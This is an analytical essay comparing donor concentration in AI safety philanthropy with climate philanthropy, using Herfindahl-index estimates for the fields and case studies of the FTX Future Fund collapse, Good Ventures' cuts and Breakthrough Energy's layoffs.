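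Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later defended it in forum comments. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI's founding had depended on it. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company before 2019, and he hoped that taking part had slowed the acceleration of AI. He also said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but conceded that one board member's influence is hard to establish.

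In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant challenged Moskovitz by comparing OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. Under those assumptions, an extra $30 million would raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63 to 73 per cent for a laboratory with $100 million, but a laboratory that could spend $1 billion would be almost certain to succeed without it. The effect of the extra money therefore depends on how much of its pledged funding OpenAI could use. Moskovitz rejected the analogy, saying that in his experience investors back AI laboratories based on a story and smaller milestones.

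The board seat, which was the grant's main purpose, didn't last. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. According to a news passage quoted in replies to *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Karnofsky later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch the rival company Anthropic.

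Fowler called the grant a foreseeable mistake, because companies rarely turn down huge profits and power, and argued that those responsible should have no further role in AI safety decisions. One person replied that when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, it seemed plausible that he would not return, so influence over the board could have mattered a great deal. Another blamed the failure on the loss of the board seat. OpenAI's later history cannot settle whether the original bet was reasonable, and a donor who accepts a 90 per cent chance of failure should expect some grants to look bad afterwards.

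Additional donors could not have stopped the grant, since any donor with $30 million could have made it, but they could have funded independent criticism of it. Hoffman worried that newcomers would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI, notice that its other AI safety grantees weren't objecting, and take their silence for consensus. Open Philanthropy said it hesitated to supply too much of any organisation's budget, partly because the grantee might then be accountable to almost nobody else. It was comfortable with the OpenAI grant because OpenAI had other large funders. Resolution began in 2026 with Coefficient as its only large funder, though it hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later.

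## How concentrated climate and AI safety giving are

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than half of the 2026 AI safety funding listed in the field's main funding digest. The ten largest foundations in US climate philanthropy together supplied half of its grants in 2014–2018. AI safety giving therefore looks far more concentrated. But close observers of climate giving also call it top-heavy, and the AI safety totals mix payments with commitments and guesses, so the real gap could be smaller.

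### The established climate foundations

Kavate and Harris used grant records from Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations, to rank US climate and clean energy funders for 2014–2018. The top ten gave $1.3 billion, half of the total. The top five (Energy Foundation and the Hewlett, Packard, Sea Change and MacArthur foundations) gave nearly 70 per cent of that $1.3 billion, or about 35 per cent of the total. The next five gave about 15 per cent of the total.

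These figures are enough to set limits on the Herfindahl index. It is lowest if the five leaders gave 7 per cent each, the next five gave 3 per cent each, and a very large number of small donors gave the rest:

H = 5 × 0.07² + 5 × 0.03² = 0.029

The effective number of donors, 1/H, was therefore at most about 34. It would be lowest, at about 13, if the largest donor gave as much as the figures allow. In that case, the largest donor gave 23 per cent, the other nine funders in the top ten gave 3 per cent each, and no donor outside the top ten gave more than 3 per cent, so H is about 0.076. The true number was probably well above 13, because Hewlett and Packard had both been leading funders since 2008, which makes it unlikely that one donor was so far ahead of nine equal ones.

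Energy Foundation, one of the top five, is a regrantor, so its grants may repeat money already counted under Hewlett or another donor. If it gave 7 per cent of the total, the average for a top-five funder, removing its grants leaves the other four with about 30 per cent of a slightly smaller total and raises the maximum effective number of donors from 34 to 36. Treating the two Simons family foundations, Sea Change and Heising-Simons, as one donor has a similarly small effect in the other direction. If they gave 7 and 3 per cent respectively, merging them adds 2 × 0.07 × 0.03, or about 0.004, to the index and lowers the maximum from 34 to about 30.

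The field was still top-heavy. No donor outside the top ten can have given more than 3 per cent of the total, or about $16 million a year, so a group that all of the top ten had refused would have needed to assemble a large budget from much smaller funders. But even in the most concentrated case, a group that had lost the largest donor's support could still apply to funders that provided more than three-quarters of the money.

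### Newer climate donors

The 2014–2018 figures predate the Bezos Earth Fund and most of the field's recent growth. According to *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), foundations worldwide gave $1.7 billion for climate mitigation in 2019, $2.3 billion in 2020, $3.4 billion in 2021, $4.2 billion in 2022 and $4.8 billion in 2023. These totals combine data from more than 90 leading climate foundations with public records. Menon and Dooley put the 2024 total at $6 billion, up 30 per cent from 2023, which implies about $4.6 billion for 2023. A small difference between the two 2023 figures is normal, because ClimateWorks revises its earlier figures every year.

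The Bezos Earth Fund gave $519.2 million in 2021, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion* (2022). That was 17 per cent of the $3.1 billion that ClimateWorks then estimated all foundations gave to climate causes that year, or 15 per cent of its later estimate of $3.4 billion. The Earth Fund's share of all climate giving, including donations from individuals, was only 4 to 7 per cent.

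The Bezos Earth Fund's share has since fallen sharply. *Jeff Bezos' $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (Elgin and Alexander, 2026) reports that the fund spent $183 million in 2025 and expected to spend at least $400 million in 2026. Menon and Dooley say early signs suggest that climate funding held steady or grew in 2025. If foundations gave at least $6 billion again, the fund's share was no more than about 3 per cent that year. In 2026, $400 million would be nearly 7 per cent of a $6 billion total. The fund's spending also includes conservation work that does little to cut emissions. *The Bezos Earth Fund has given away $2.4 billion* (Lake, 2026) reports, for example, that the fund's latest $100 million commitment is for species close to extinction.

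MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, may now be the larger donor. She gave more than $1 billion to environmental groups in 2025, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Elgin and Alexander. Kavate and Harris report that she gave $125 million for climate in 2020. Panorama Global, a nonprofit that analyses her giving, puts her 2025 total for all causes at $7.17 billion. Not all of her grants to environmental groups are for climate, and many of her gifts are unrestricted, so recipients decide how to use them. If $1 billion went to climate mitigation and other donors gave $6 billion, her share would be 14 per cent.

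Some established institutions have also made large new pledges. In 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation committed $1 billion over five years, which averages $200 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the 2024 foundation total. Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $200 million over three years to help US mayors cut emissions, which averages about 1 per cent of that total a year. Its full share is larger because it also runs other climate programmes. Elgin and Alexander add that Steve Ballmer's Rainier Climate and the Sergey Brin Family Foundation have quietly increased their climate giving in recent years.

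H can never exceed the largest donor's share, because each donor's squared share is at most that donor's share multiplied by the largest one, and the shares add up to 1. If the Earth Fund was the largest foundation donor in 2021, H was at most 0.17 and there were at least six effective donors. The number would have been that low only if six donors as large as the Earth Fund had supplied nearly all the money. H could have reached 0.33 in 2024 only if one foundation had given about $2 billion that year. The Earth Fund has given $2.4 billion in total since it was founded, and there is no sign of another climate foundation giving on that scale.

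Adding individual donors makes climate giving look even less concentrated. ClimateWorks estimates that foundations and individuals together gave $11.7–18.4 billion for mitigation in 2024. Foundations supplied between a third and a half of that. If every individual gift were small, including them would divide the index by roughly four to nine, but some are very large, so the reduction would be smaller. Foundation totals are fairer to compare with AI safety giving, because counts of AI safety money also leave out most small donors.

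### AI safety giving from 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In August 2026, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and building up the field. They exclude its biosecurity grants, which came to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Coefficient doesn't say whether the AI safety figures include its AI policy grants.

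Narrower and wider definitions give quite different totals for the same year. Technical AI safety research accounted for $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter. The November 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports $409 million for 2025 by adding Coefficient's published grant lists for its main AI fund ($324 million) and for a fund that covers catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million). That total probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI.

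The same edition estimates what each major AI safety funder gave in 2025 and would give in 2026. It lists several organisations not mentioned above. The Astralis Foundation pools money from well over a dozen donors and concentrates on Asia and Europe. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, recommends grants through a process similar to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes quick grants with money from several donors. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

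| Organisation | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2.4% |
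| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1.1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | 1.8% |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

If each organisation counts as one donor, H was about 0.54 in 2025, or 1.8 effective donors. For 2026 it is about 0.33, or 3.0 effective donors. Coefficient's share fell from 72 to 54 per cent even though its giving more than doubled, because the others' combined giving rose more than fivefold. Replacing $409 million with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million changes the 2025 result only slightly, to a share of 69 per cent and 2.0 effective donors.

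Figures for 2024 are less complete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million, Longview directed less than $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund that closed in 2026, gave $5–6 million. With Coefficient's $168 million, the total is about $245 million, nearly 70 per cent of it from Coefficient. Including donors without a published 2024 figure would lower that share somewhat. Coefficient's dominance evidently changed little between 2024 and 2025, and most of the apparent diversification came in 2026.

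That diversification depends heavily on forecasts. Astralis had mobilised just over $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, including animal welfare. The bulletin's figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that has since disappeared. If these organisations give less to AI safety than planned, and Coefficient meets its own forecast, Coefficient's share will be higher than 54 per cent.

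Longview's figure shows how unstable the estimates are. The July edition of the bulletin estimated that Longview would move $350 million in 2026. It based this on a running total on Longview's website, which rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubled the increase to cover the full year. Doubling assumes that Longview's donors give at a steady pace, but a few big gifts early in the year could have produced the same increase. By November the estimate was down to $200 million.

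The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also uncertain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Some of the money will probably go to work outside AI safety, such as biosecurity. Leaving the foundation out of the November table raises Coefficient's share from 54 to 62 per cent.

### Commitments and payments

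Multi-year grants enter the climate and AI safety figures differently. Esmaeili and colleagues explain that ClimateWorks counts annual payments where it can, so a $50 million gift paid over ten years adds $5 million a year. It counts a major pledge only after payments begin. Coefficient's headline figures include the full commitment in the year it is made. For example, its two-year grant to Redwood Research and three-year grant to Epoch AI together add about $138 million to its commitments. Under ClimateWorks' method, they would add only about $58 million a year if paid in equal annual installments.

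In a rapidly growing field, commitments can greatly exceed a year's payments. If Coefficient paid out only half of its $1 billion in 2026 and every other organisation in the table paid its full amount, Coefficient's share would fall to 37 per cent and the effective number of donors would rise to 4.8. This scenario exaggerates the correction, because other funders also make multi-year grants and Coefficient still has payments to make on earlier ones. However, it shows that the difference between counting commitments and counting payments matters more than most of the gaps in the data.

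The table compares the main versions of the 2026 estimate.

| Figures used for 2026 | Coefficient's share | H | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| July edition | 56% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| July edition, with Longview at $177 million | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| July edition, with the OpenAI Foundation at $130 million | 60% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| July edition, with both changes | 67% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| November edition | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
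| November edition, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| November edition, with half of Coefficient's commitments | 37% | 0.21 | 4.8 |

The OpenAI Foundation's accounts have the same problem on a larger scale. The bulletin cites a September 2026 Inside Philanthropy report that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out just under $200 million. Its goal of giving at least $1 billion within a year refers to approved agreements. In climate, Elgin and Alexander reported in June 2026 that the Bezos Earth Fund had allocated $2.8 billion, or 28 per cent, of its $10 billion pledge, whereas Lake's October figure for money given away was $2.4 billion. *What's inside the $10B Bezos Earth Fund?* (Si, 2024) put the amount disbursed by May 2024 at $1.7 billion. The fund therefore gave away roughly $290 million a year between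 May 2024 and October 2026, which is a better guide than its pledge to how much it currently contributes to climate philanthropy.

Published grant lists, by contrast, can understate giving because they can lag far behind commitments. By November 2026, Coefficient's two lists showed only $287 million for that year, less than it had committed in August alone. They omitted the $160 million grant to Resolution. Comparing the listed total with the other organisations' forecasts would put Coefficient's share at about 25 per cent, less than half the bulletin's estimate.

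### Money outside the usual network

The bulletin comes from Manifund, a funding platform with close ties to the effective altruism movement, so it may miss donors whom that community doesn't know well. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are the clearest examples in its table of money from outside the movement, and together they account for about 15 per cent of the 2026 total.

Some of the bulletin's omissions are deliberate. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to AI safety and security research in the UK. Mercor, a company that connects experts with AI developers, committed $5 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, made $7 million of grants in 2025. If all three were counted, with NVIDIA's gift at $50 million a year, Coefficient's 2026 share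 would fall only from 54 to 52 per cent. The bulletin also leaves out some non-philanthropic money, such as a US government programme that funds university research on AI interpretability and control.

Manifund has also built a database called Trace, which is meant to record every AI safety grant. When it launched in August 2026, it covered $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*, and by November it covered $3.5 billion from more than 800. The field can have this many funders and only about three effective donors because small donors barely affect an index based on squared shares. A thousand donors giving $10,000 each would supply $10 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the 2026 total.

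Manifund's *Trace* (2026) is useful for finding small grants, but its totals are less reliable. It warns that its figures for funders who don't report their donations are "best guesses" and that AI applied most of the cause labels. It estimates $25 million for AISTOF in 2026, compared with $40 million in the bulletin, and can itemise only 9 per cent of the $47 million it attributes to AISTOF across all years. Using the lower 2026 figure would raise Coefficient's share by less than half a percentage point.

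Much more money would have to be missing from the bulletin for AI safety giving to be as spread out as climate giving. The Bezos Earth Fund provided about a sixth of foundation climate giving in 2021. For $1 billion to be a sixth of AI safety philanthropy in 2026, the field's total would have to be $6 billion, which means the bulletin would be missing more than $4 billion. That is more than the total of all AI safety grants in Trace, which go back to 2007.

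### Dollars that appear twice

Regrantors cause double counting in both fields. In AI safety, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants. AISTOF pays some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons and another $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The bulletin counts BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund separately from the donors that finance them.

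BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together account for $23 million of the 2026 total. Even if all of that and the $2 million in Lightcone Commons were counted twice, removing the duplicates would raise Coefficient's share only from 54.0 to 54.7 per cent. This supports the bulletin's view that overlaps between its rows shouldn't change the overall picture.

Climate regrantors are much larger relative to their field. Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks together received $688 million in 2014–2018, equal to about a quarter of the grants in Kavate and Harris's data. ClimateWorks takes steps to remove duplicates from its annual statistics, but a dollar that goes from Bezos to ClimateWorks and then to a campaign group can still count towards either Bezos's share or ClimateWorks' share. Counting it towards Bezos's share measures how concentrated the sources of money are, while counting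 it towards ClimateWorks' share comes closer to measuring who advises those sources, although donors earmark much of what they give to regrantors.

### Concentration among sources and advisers

The November table lists sources of money together with funding vehicles and advisers. Coefficient and Longview mainly direct other people's money, while the OpenAI Foundation directs its own, so identifying the sources requires tracing the money back through each organisation.

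Coefficient directed just over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million, or about a fifth, for donors other than Good Ventures. If those donors also supplied a fifth of its $1 billion in AI safety commitments in 2026, Good Ventures would supply $800 million. Moskovitz also gives through other organisations. In 2026 he became the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, supplying $29.0 million to Tallinn's $34.1 million. He also offered about $5 million for the first Lightcone Commons round, to which Tallinn offered $10 million. With the $800 million estimate for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna would supply about $834 million, or 45 per cent of AI safety philanthropy in 2026. Tallinn's share would be just over 2 per cent.

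These figures imply an H of at least 0.22 and at most about 4.5 effective sources. The calculation counts Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation as one source each, and assumes that each of the donors who give through Longview, Astralis, AISTOF or Coefficient's other partnerships is small. The true number of effective sources is lower if a few of those donors are very rich, or if Good Ventures pays for more than four-fifths of Coefficient's AI grants. If Good Ventures pays for all of the grants, there are about 3.0 effective sources.

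The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows how one grant round can diversify while the field does not. In 2025 Tallinn was its only source, so H for the round was 1. When Moskovitz joined, H fell to about 0.50, or two effective sources. But his fortune already supplied most of the field's funding, so his $29 million made AI safety slightly more concentrated by source, unless it replaced money that Good Ventures would otherwise have given.

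Moskovitz's $29 million gift meant that more advisers helped decide how to spend his money. He could have given it through Good Ventures instead, with Coefficient's staff choosing the grants. The 2026 round had twelve evaluators across its Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Freedom track recommended $31.2 million, the Main track $13.5 million and the Fairness track $8.0 million, while a computed average accounted for the other $10.4 million. Counted the same way as the 2025 round, this split amounts to 3.0 effective advisers.

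At Longview, by contrast, many donors rely on a few advisers. Its private funds are open to people giving more than $100,000. Longview had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about its fund for smaller donors. If a team of that size moves $200 million this year, each grantmaker will be responsible for about $33 million on average. Longview has since hired more staff, which lowers the average, but a small group would still be advising on a sum three times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round.

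If each organisation in the November table counts as one adviser, AI safety has about 3.0 effective advisers, compared with 3.0 to 4.5 effective sources. This somewhat supports the idea that advice is more concentrated than wealth, though the difference depends on how much of Coefficient's AI money comes from other donors. Coefficient's advice also comes from more than one person. According to the bulletin, it has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams, though their judgements are not fully independent because they share an employer, a strategy and a main donor.

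Climate's nearest equivalent to Coefficient is a pair of regrantors, Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks, which had separate staff. Even if they had freely chosen how to spend everything they received in 2014–2018, together they would have directed about a quarter of the money in the data. Coefficient alone directs more than half of AI safety's expected 2026 total.

### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

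A few big funders dominate climate philanthropy, as Kavate and Harris say. In 2021 they expected Bezos, Scott and other rich newcomers to add money but "reinforce the dynamic of top-heavy dominance", which was reasonable because Bezos had just become the field's largest donor almost overnight. But they also noted that the field had become less top-heavy in the preceding years, and the Bezos Earth Fund's share of foundation giving has since fallen from about a sixth to perhaps 3 per cent. Scott's gifts could restore some of that concentration, depending on how much of her environmental giving goes to climate and whether she keeps giving at this level.

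AI safety philanthropy is much more concentrated than climate philanthropy. US climate philanthropy had between 13 and 34 effective donors in 2014–2018, while AI safety has around three in 2026. The highest estimate for AI safety, which counts only half of Coefficient's commitments, is 4.8, still well below the climate minimum of 13. The climate data cover only US grants and are several years old, but worldwide figures also suggest that climate giving is less concentrated, since no known climate foundation supplies close to a third of the total.

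Treating allied donors as one would widen the gap further. Moskovitz and Tallinn now fund the same grant rounds, and Coefficient, Longview and several of the smaller AI safety funders belong to the same social and professional network. Counting everyone in the November table except the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences as one donor would give that donor 85 per cent of the money and reduce the effective number of donors to 1.3. But this overstates the concentration, because members of the network often disagree, as the evaluators' recommendations to Tallinn show.

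The argument that the contrast is overdrawn is more convincing for individual grantees. Few organisations can apply to every funder in their field, and many areas of climate philanthropy are small. In Brazil, for example, foundations gave about $95 million for climate mitigation in 2023, but only $1.2 million of it was for reducing dependence on fossil fuels, according to Esmaeili and colleagues. A single foundation could easily have supplied all of that. A Brazilian group campaigning against new oil projects may depend on one donor as much as an AI safety group depends on Coefficient, even though climate has many more large funders.

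## What happened when large donors left or changed course

The damage a departing donor does depends first on how much of the field's money that donor supplied. If a donor with share s leaves, the others were giving the remaining 1 − s. To restore the old total, they must increase their own giving by

s / (1 − s)

If a donor who gives a tenth of the money leaves, the others must give 11 per cent more to keep total funding the same, and if the donor gave half, they must double their giving. The table shows this calculation for the largest donors in each field. Its last column is based on the remaining donors giving 30 per cent more each year, the rate at which foundation giving for climate mitigation grew in 2024.

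| Donor who leaves | Share | Increase the others need | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos Earth Fund, 2025 | 3% | 3% | 0.1 years |
| Bezos Earth Fund, 2021 | 17% | 20% | 0.7 years |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, 2026 | 45% | 82% | 2.3 years |
| Coefficient and all its clients, 2026 | 61% | 156% | 3.6 years |

Most estimates of Coefficient's share of AI safety giving in 2026 fall between 54 and 67 per cent, so 61 per cent is near the middle. Recovery might take much less than 3.6 years, because the other AI safety funders expect to give more than five times as much in 2026 as in 2025. At that pace they would fill the gap in about seven months, but much of the increase is still a forecast.

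Neither field's largest donor has left entirely yet. The departures so far suggest that the effect of losing a donor depends on more than the amount withdrawn, because the remaining donors may not want to fund the same work.

### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 is the closest AI safety philanthropy has come to losing one of its main donors. The fund's money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. The fund opened in February 2022, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By August, its AI safety grants totaled about $32 million.

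FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran the Future Fund, resigned and warned that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some university researchers never received the money they were expecting, and others tried to repay their grants without waiting to be ordered to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

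According to the dates in EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*, Nonlinear, a small AI safety charity, announced emergency funding two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy invited applications from stranded grantees three days after that. Stern (2022), in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, wrote that Open Philanthropy would consider the benefits of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, and that "possibly a sizeable fraction" of applications would fail. One applicant reported having to submit only material already sent to the Future Fund. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, says Open Philanthropy helped some of the stranded organisations but not how many or how much money they received, so it is unclear how much of the lost funding was replaced.

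FTX's collapse also hurt organisations that had never taken its money. Karnofsky (2022) explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would have many more applicants and would have to fund a smaller proportion of them. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and the effective altruism community until early 2023, but continued to honour existing commitments and to pay for whatever its core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption.

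During the pause, staff ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. They sorted the grants into tiers and chose a cut-off that the organisation could afford for many years. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) reports that about 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by value, would have clearly met the new standard. Another 30 per cent would have met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the total share that would have qualified was 55 per cent.

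In a simplified example of how one donor's exit can have this effect, two donors each fund ten projects of equal cost, with the same mix of good and mediocre work. If one donor leaves, the other can still afford only ten of the twenty. If it chooses the best ten, it will take on about five of the departed donor's projects and drop about five of its own. FTX's exit was one of several reasons for Open Philanthropy's higher standard. Open Philanthropy's assets had also shrunk when share prices fell, and the number of promising applicants was growing.

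Open Philanthropy could have filled more of the gap. Under its new standard, its spending could roughly double before it would be on course to use up the money available for this work within 20 years. One reader of Karnofsky's first post urged Open Philanthropy to spend much more over the following year. Others replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove that a project deserved money from other donors. How well a field withstands the loss of a large donor therefore depends on the remaining donors' judgement as well as their wealth, and some projects that lose their funding may not deserve to survive.

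The Future Fund's collapse also ended a way of finding projects. By June 2022, $11 million of the fund's $20 million for AI had gone through its regrantors, a group of more than 100 people who each had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. They recommended grants to the fund, which usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund said it wouldn't have known about most of these projects otherwise. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant, but all of them lost their budgets at once. Open Philanthropy offered to consider stranded grantees for funding, but this did not replace the regrantors.

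The field became more dependent on Good Ventures, already its largest donor, which provided most of the money when funding later recovered. Berger wrote that FTX's collapse had cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. To make up the difference, the remaining donors would have had to more than double their giving. Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending in this area over the next few years but made little progress in 2023, when it focused on hiring. Its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff responsible for them had only doubled. In 2024 it committed $168 million to AI safety, about five times what the Future Fund had given by August 2022.

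FTX's bankruptcy administrators also recovered money that grantees had already received. They collected about $70 million, across all causes, from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to a passage quoted in *FTX examiner report*. BERI, which supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX money. The administrators also sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said it had already spent most of its roughly $4 million from FTX and had run out of money by early 2023.

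The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a charity that was the legal home of several effective altruism organisations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. According to its *EV updates*, the charity paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022. It then decided to turn its projects into independent legal entities, partly to make the wider movement more resilient. Sharing one legal entity had saved the projects administrative work but exposed them all to the same legal claim.

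### Good Ventures' withdrawals

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding some kinds of work across its causes, though it has never left AI safety. It said it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. Open Philanthropy had given more than $750 million in 2023, so at that rate the cuts came to at most about $38 million a year. Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities. It had already told the grantees most directly affected, and it hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

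The announcement didn't name the sub-causes. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the decision, one participant listed wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and digital minds (the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Another said some of the cuts were to AI work. Moskovitz wrote that every additional cause took energy and attention as well as money. He wasn't persuaded that insect welfare deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and said he would prefer someone who felt strongly about the issue to "take the wheel".

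A cut that is small for the donor can be very large for a specialised group. If Good Ventures had supplied 90 per cent of the money for a small research area, the other donors would have needed to give ten times as much to keep the area's funding steady. The cuts also affected the think tank Rethink Priorities, though mostly outside AI safety. Replying to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, a staff member wrote that Good Ventures had supported much of the think tank's work over the previous 18 months. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026. The think tank's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding, and its research on digital minds had raised some money but no long-term commitments.

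Open Philanthropy had also dropped some of its support for Lightcone before the announcement. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that after six months of delays Open Philanthropy declined to fund anything except LessWrong. That excluded Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help donors other than Tallinn give to the field. Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy was largely responsible for how centralised funding had become. Another participant thought it more natural for Tallinn to fund Lightspeed, to keep it independent of the largest donor. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and energy and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". He had seen FTX as a sign that more donors were coming, but in 2024 he wrote that "'Tomorrow, there will be more of us' doesn't feel true anymore."

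By autumn 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding digital minds research and considering a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. The interruption had lasted more than a year, and a small research team can easily break up in less time than that.

### Breakthrough Energy and Catalyst

The best-documented recent exit in climate philanthropy came in March 2025, when Breakthrough Energy dismissed dozens of employees, including everyone in Europe, the whole US public policy team and the partnerships staff, according to Energy Connects' *Bill Gates' Climate Group Lays Off US and Europe Policy Teams* (2025). Marshall (2025), in *Bill Gates' clean energy group slashes staff*, adds that several philanthropic staff also lost their jobs, and that the policy team had to leave by the end of that week. Cipher News, a Breakthrough-funded climate publication with six journalists, had some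 months of funding left to find new backers. Breakthrough's investment arms were unaffected at the time.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, calls Breakthrough the largest funder of energy innovation policy. In less than a month, Founders Pledge's Climate Fund gave $3.5 million to set up the Innovation Initiative, where former Breakthrough staff could continue developing policy and coordinating other advocates. The fund later gave another $600,000, labelled a "Breakthrough Energy Replacement Grant", through DEPLOY/US, which supports climate groups on the political right. From April it paid $1.2 million for a similar coordinating body in Europe.

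Founders Pledge could act quickly because it already knew the field and had money available. Its Climate Fund made $38.8 million of grants in 2025 and still had $50.5 million at the end of the year. Re-employing an experienced team was also easier than building one. The grants could keep people working together, but they preserved only part of what Breakthrough had provided, because a successor organisation can't promise other groups the support of one of the world's richest people.

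Latitude Media reports that Breakthrough later ended new investments by Catalyst, a fund that opened in 2021 with about $1.5 billion. Catalyst combined money from philanthropists, companies and governments to pay for the first commercial projects using technologies such as low-carbon cement and long-duration energy storage. Ordinary infrastructure investors usually want a long operating record, which a new technology can't have. Lara Pierpoint of Prime Coalition, which puts philanthropic money into young climate companies, said, "There isn't a replacement for what Catalyst was doing."

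The replacement sum is correct only if the remaining donors keep giving at least as much as before, and they might give less after an exit like Catalyst's. Catalyst aimed to mobilise $15 billion in total, or roughly nine dollars from others for each dollar of its own. Suppose a new plant costs $100 million, and a philanthropist has offered $10 million on condition that a larger partner pays $60 million. If the partner withdraws, the plant loses the philanthropist's $10 million too. The US Department of Energy was also cancelling billions of dollars in awards, including some to companies that Catalyst had backed. Pierpoint said many willing philanthropists were looking at the two withdrawals and concluding, "I can't solve this on my own."

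### Losses within a stable total

Total climate giving seems to have held up despite these changes. Menon and Dooley report early signs that it held steady or grew in 2025, the year of Breakthrough's cuts. Over a longer period, the Bezos Earth Fund's annual giving fell from $519 million in 2021 to $183 million in 2025, so the other foundations needed to give about 13 per cent more to make up the difference. If foundations gave $6 billion for mitigation in 2025, as they did in 2024, the others had roughly doubled their giving since 2021, which more than covered the fund's cut.

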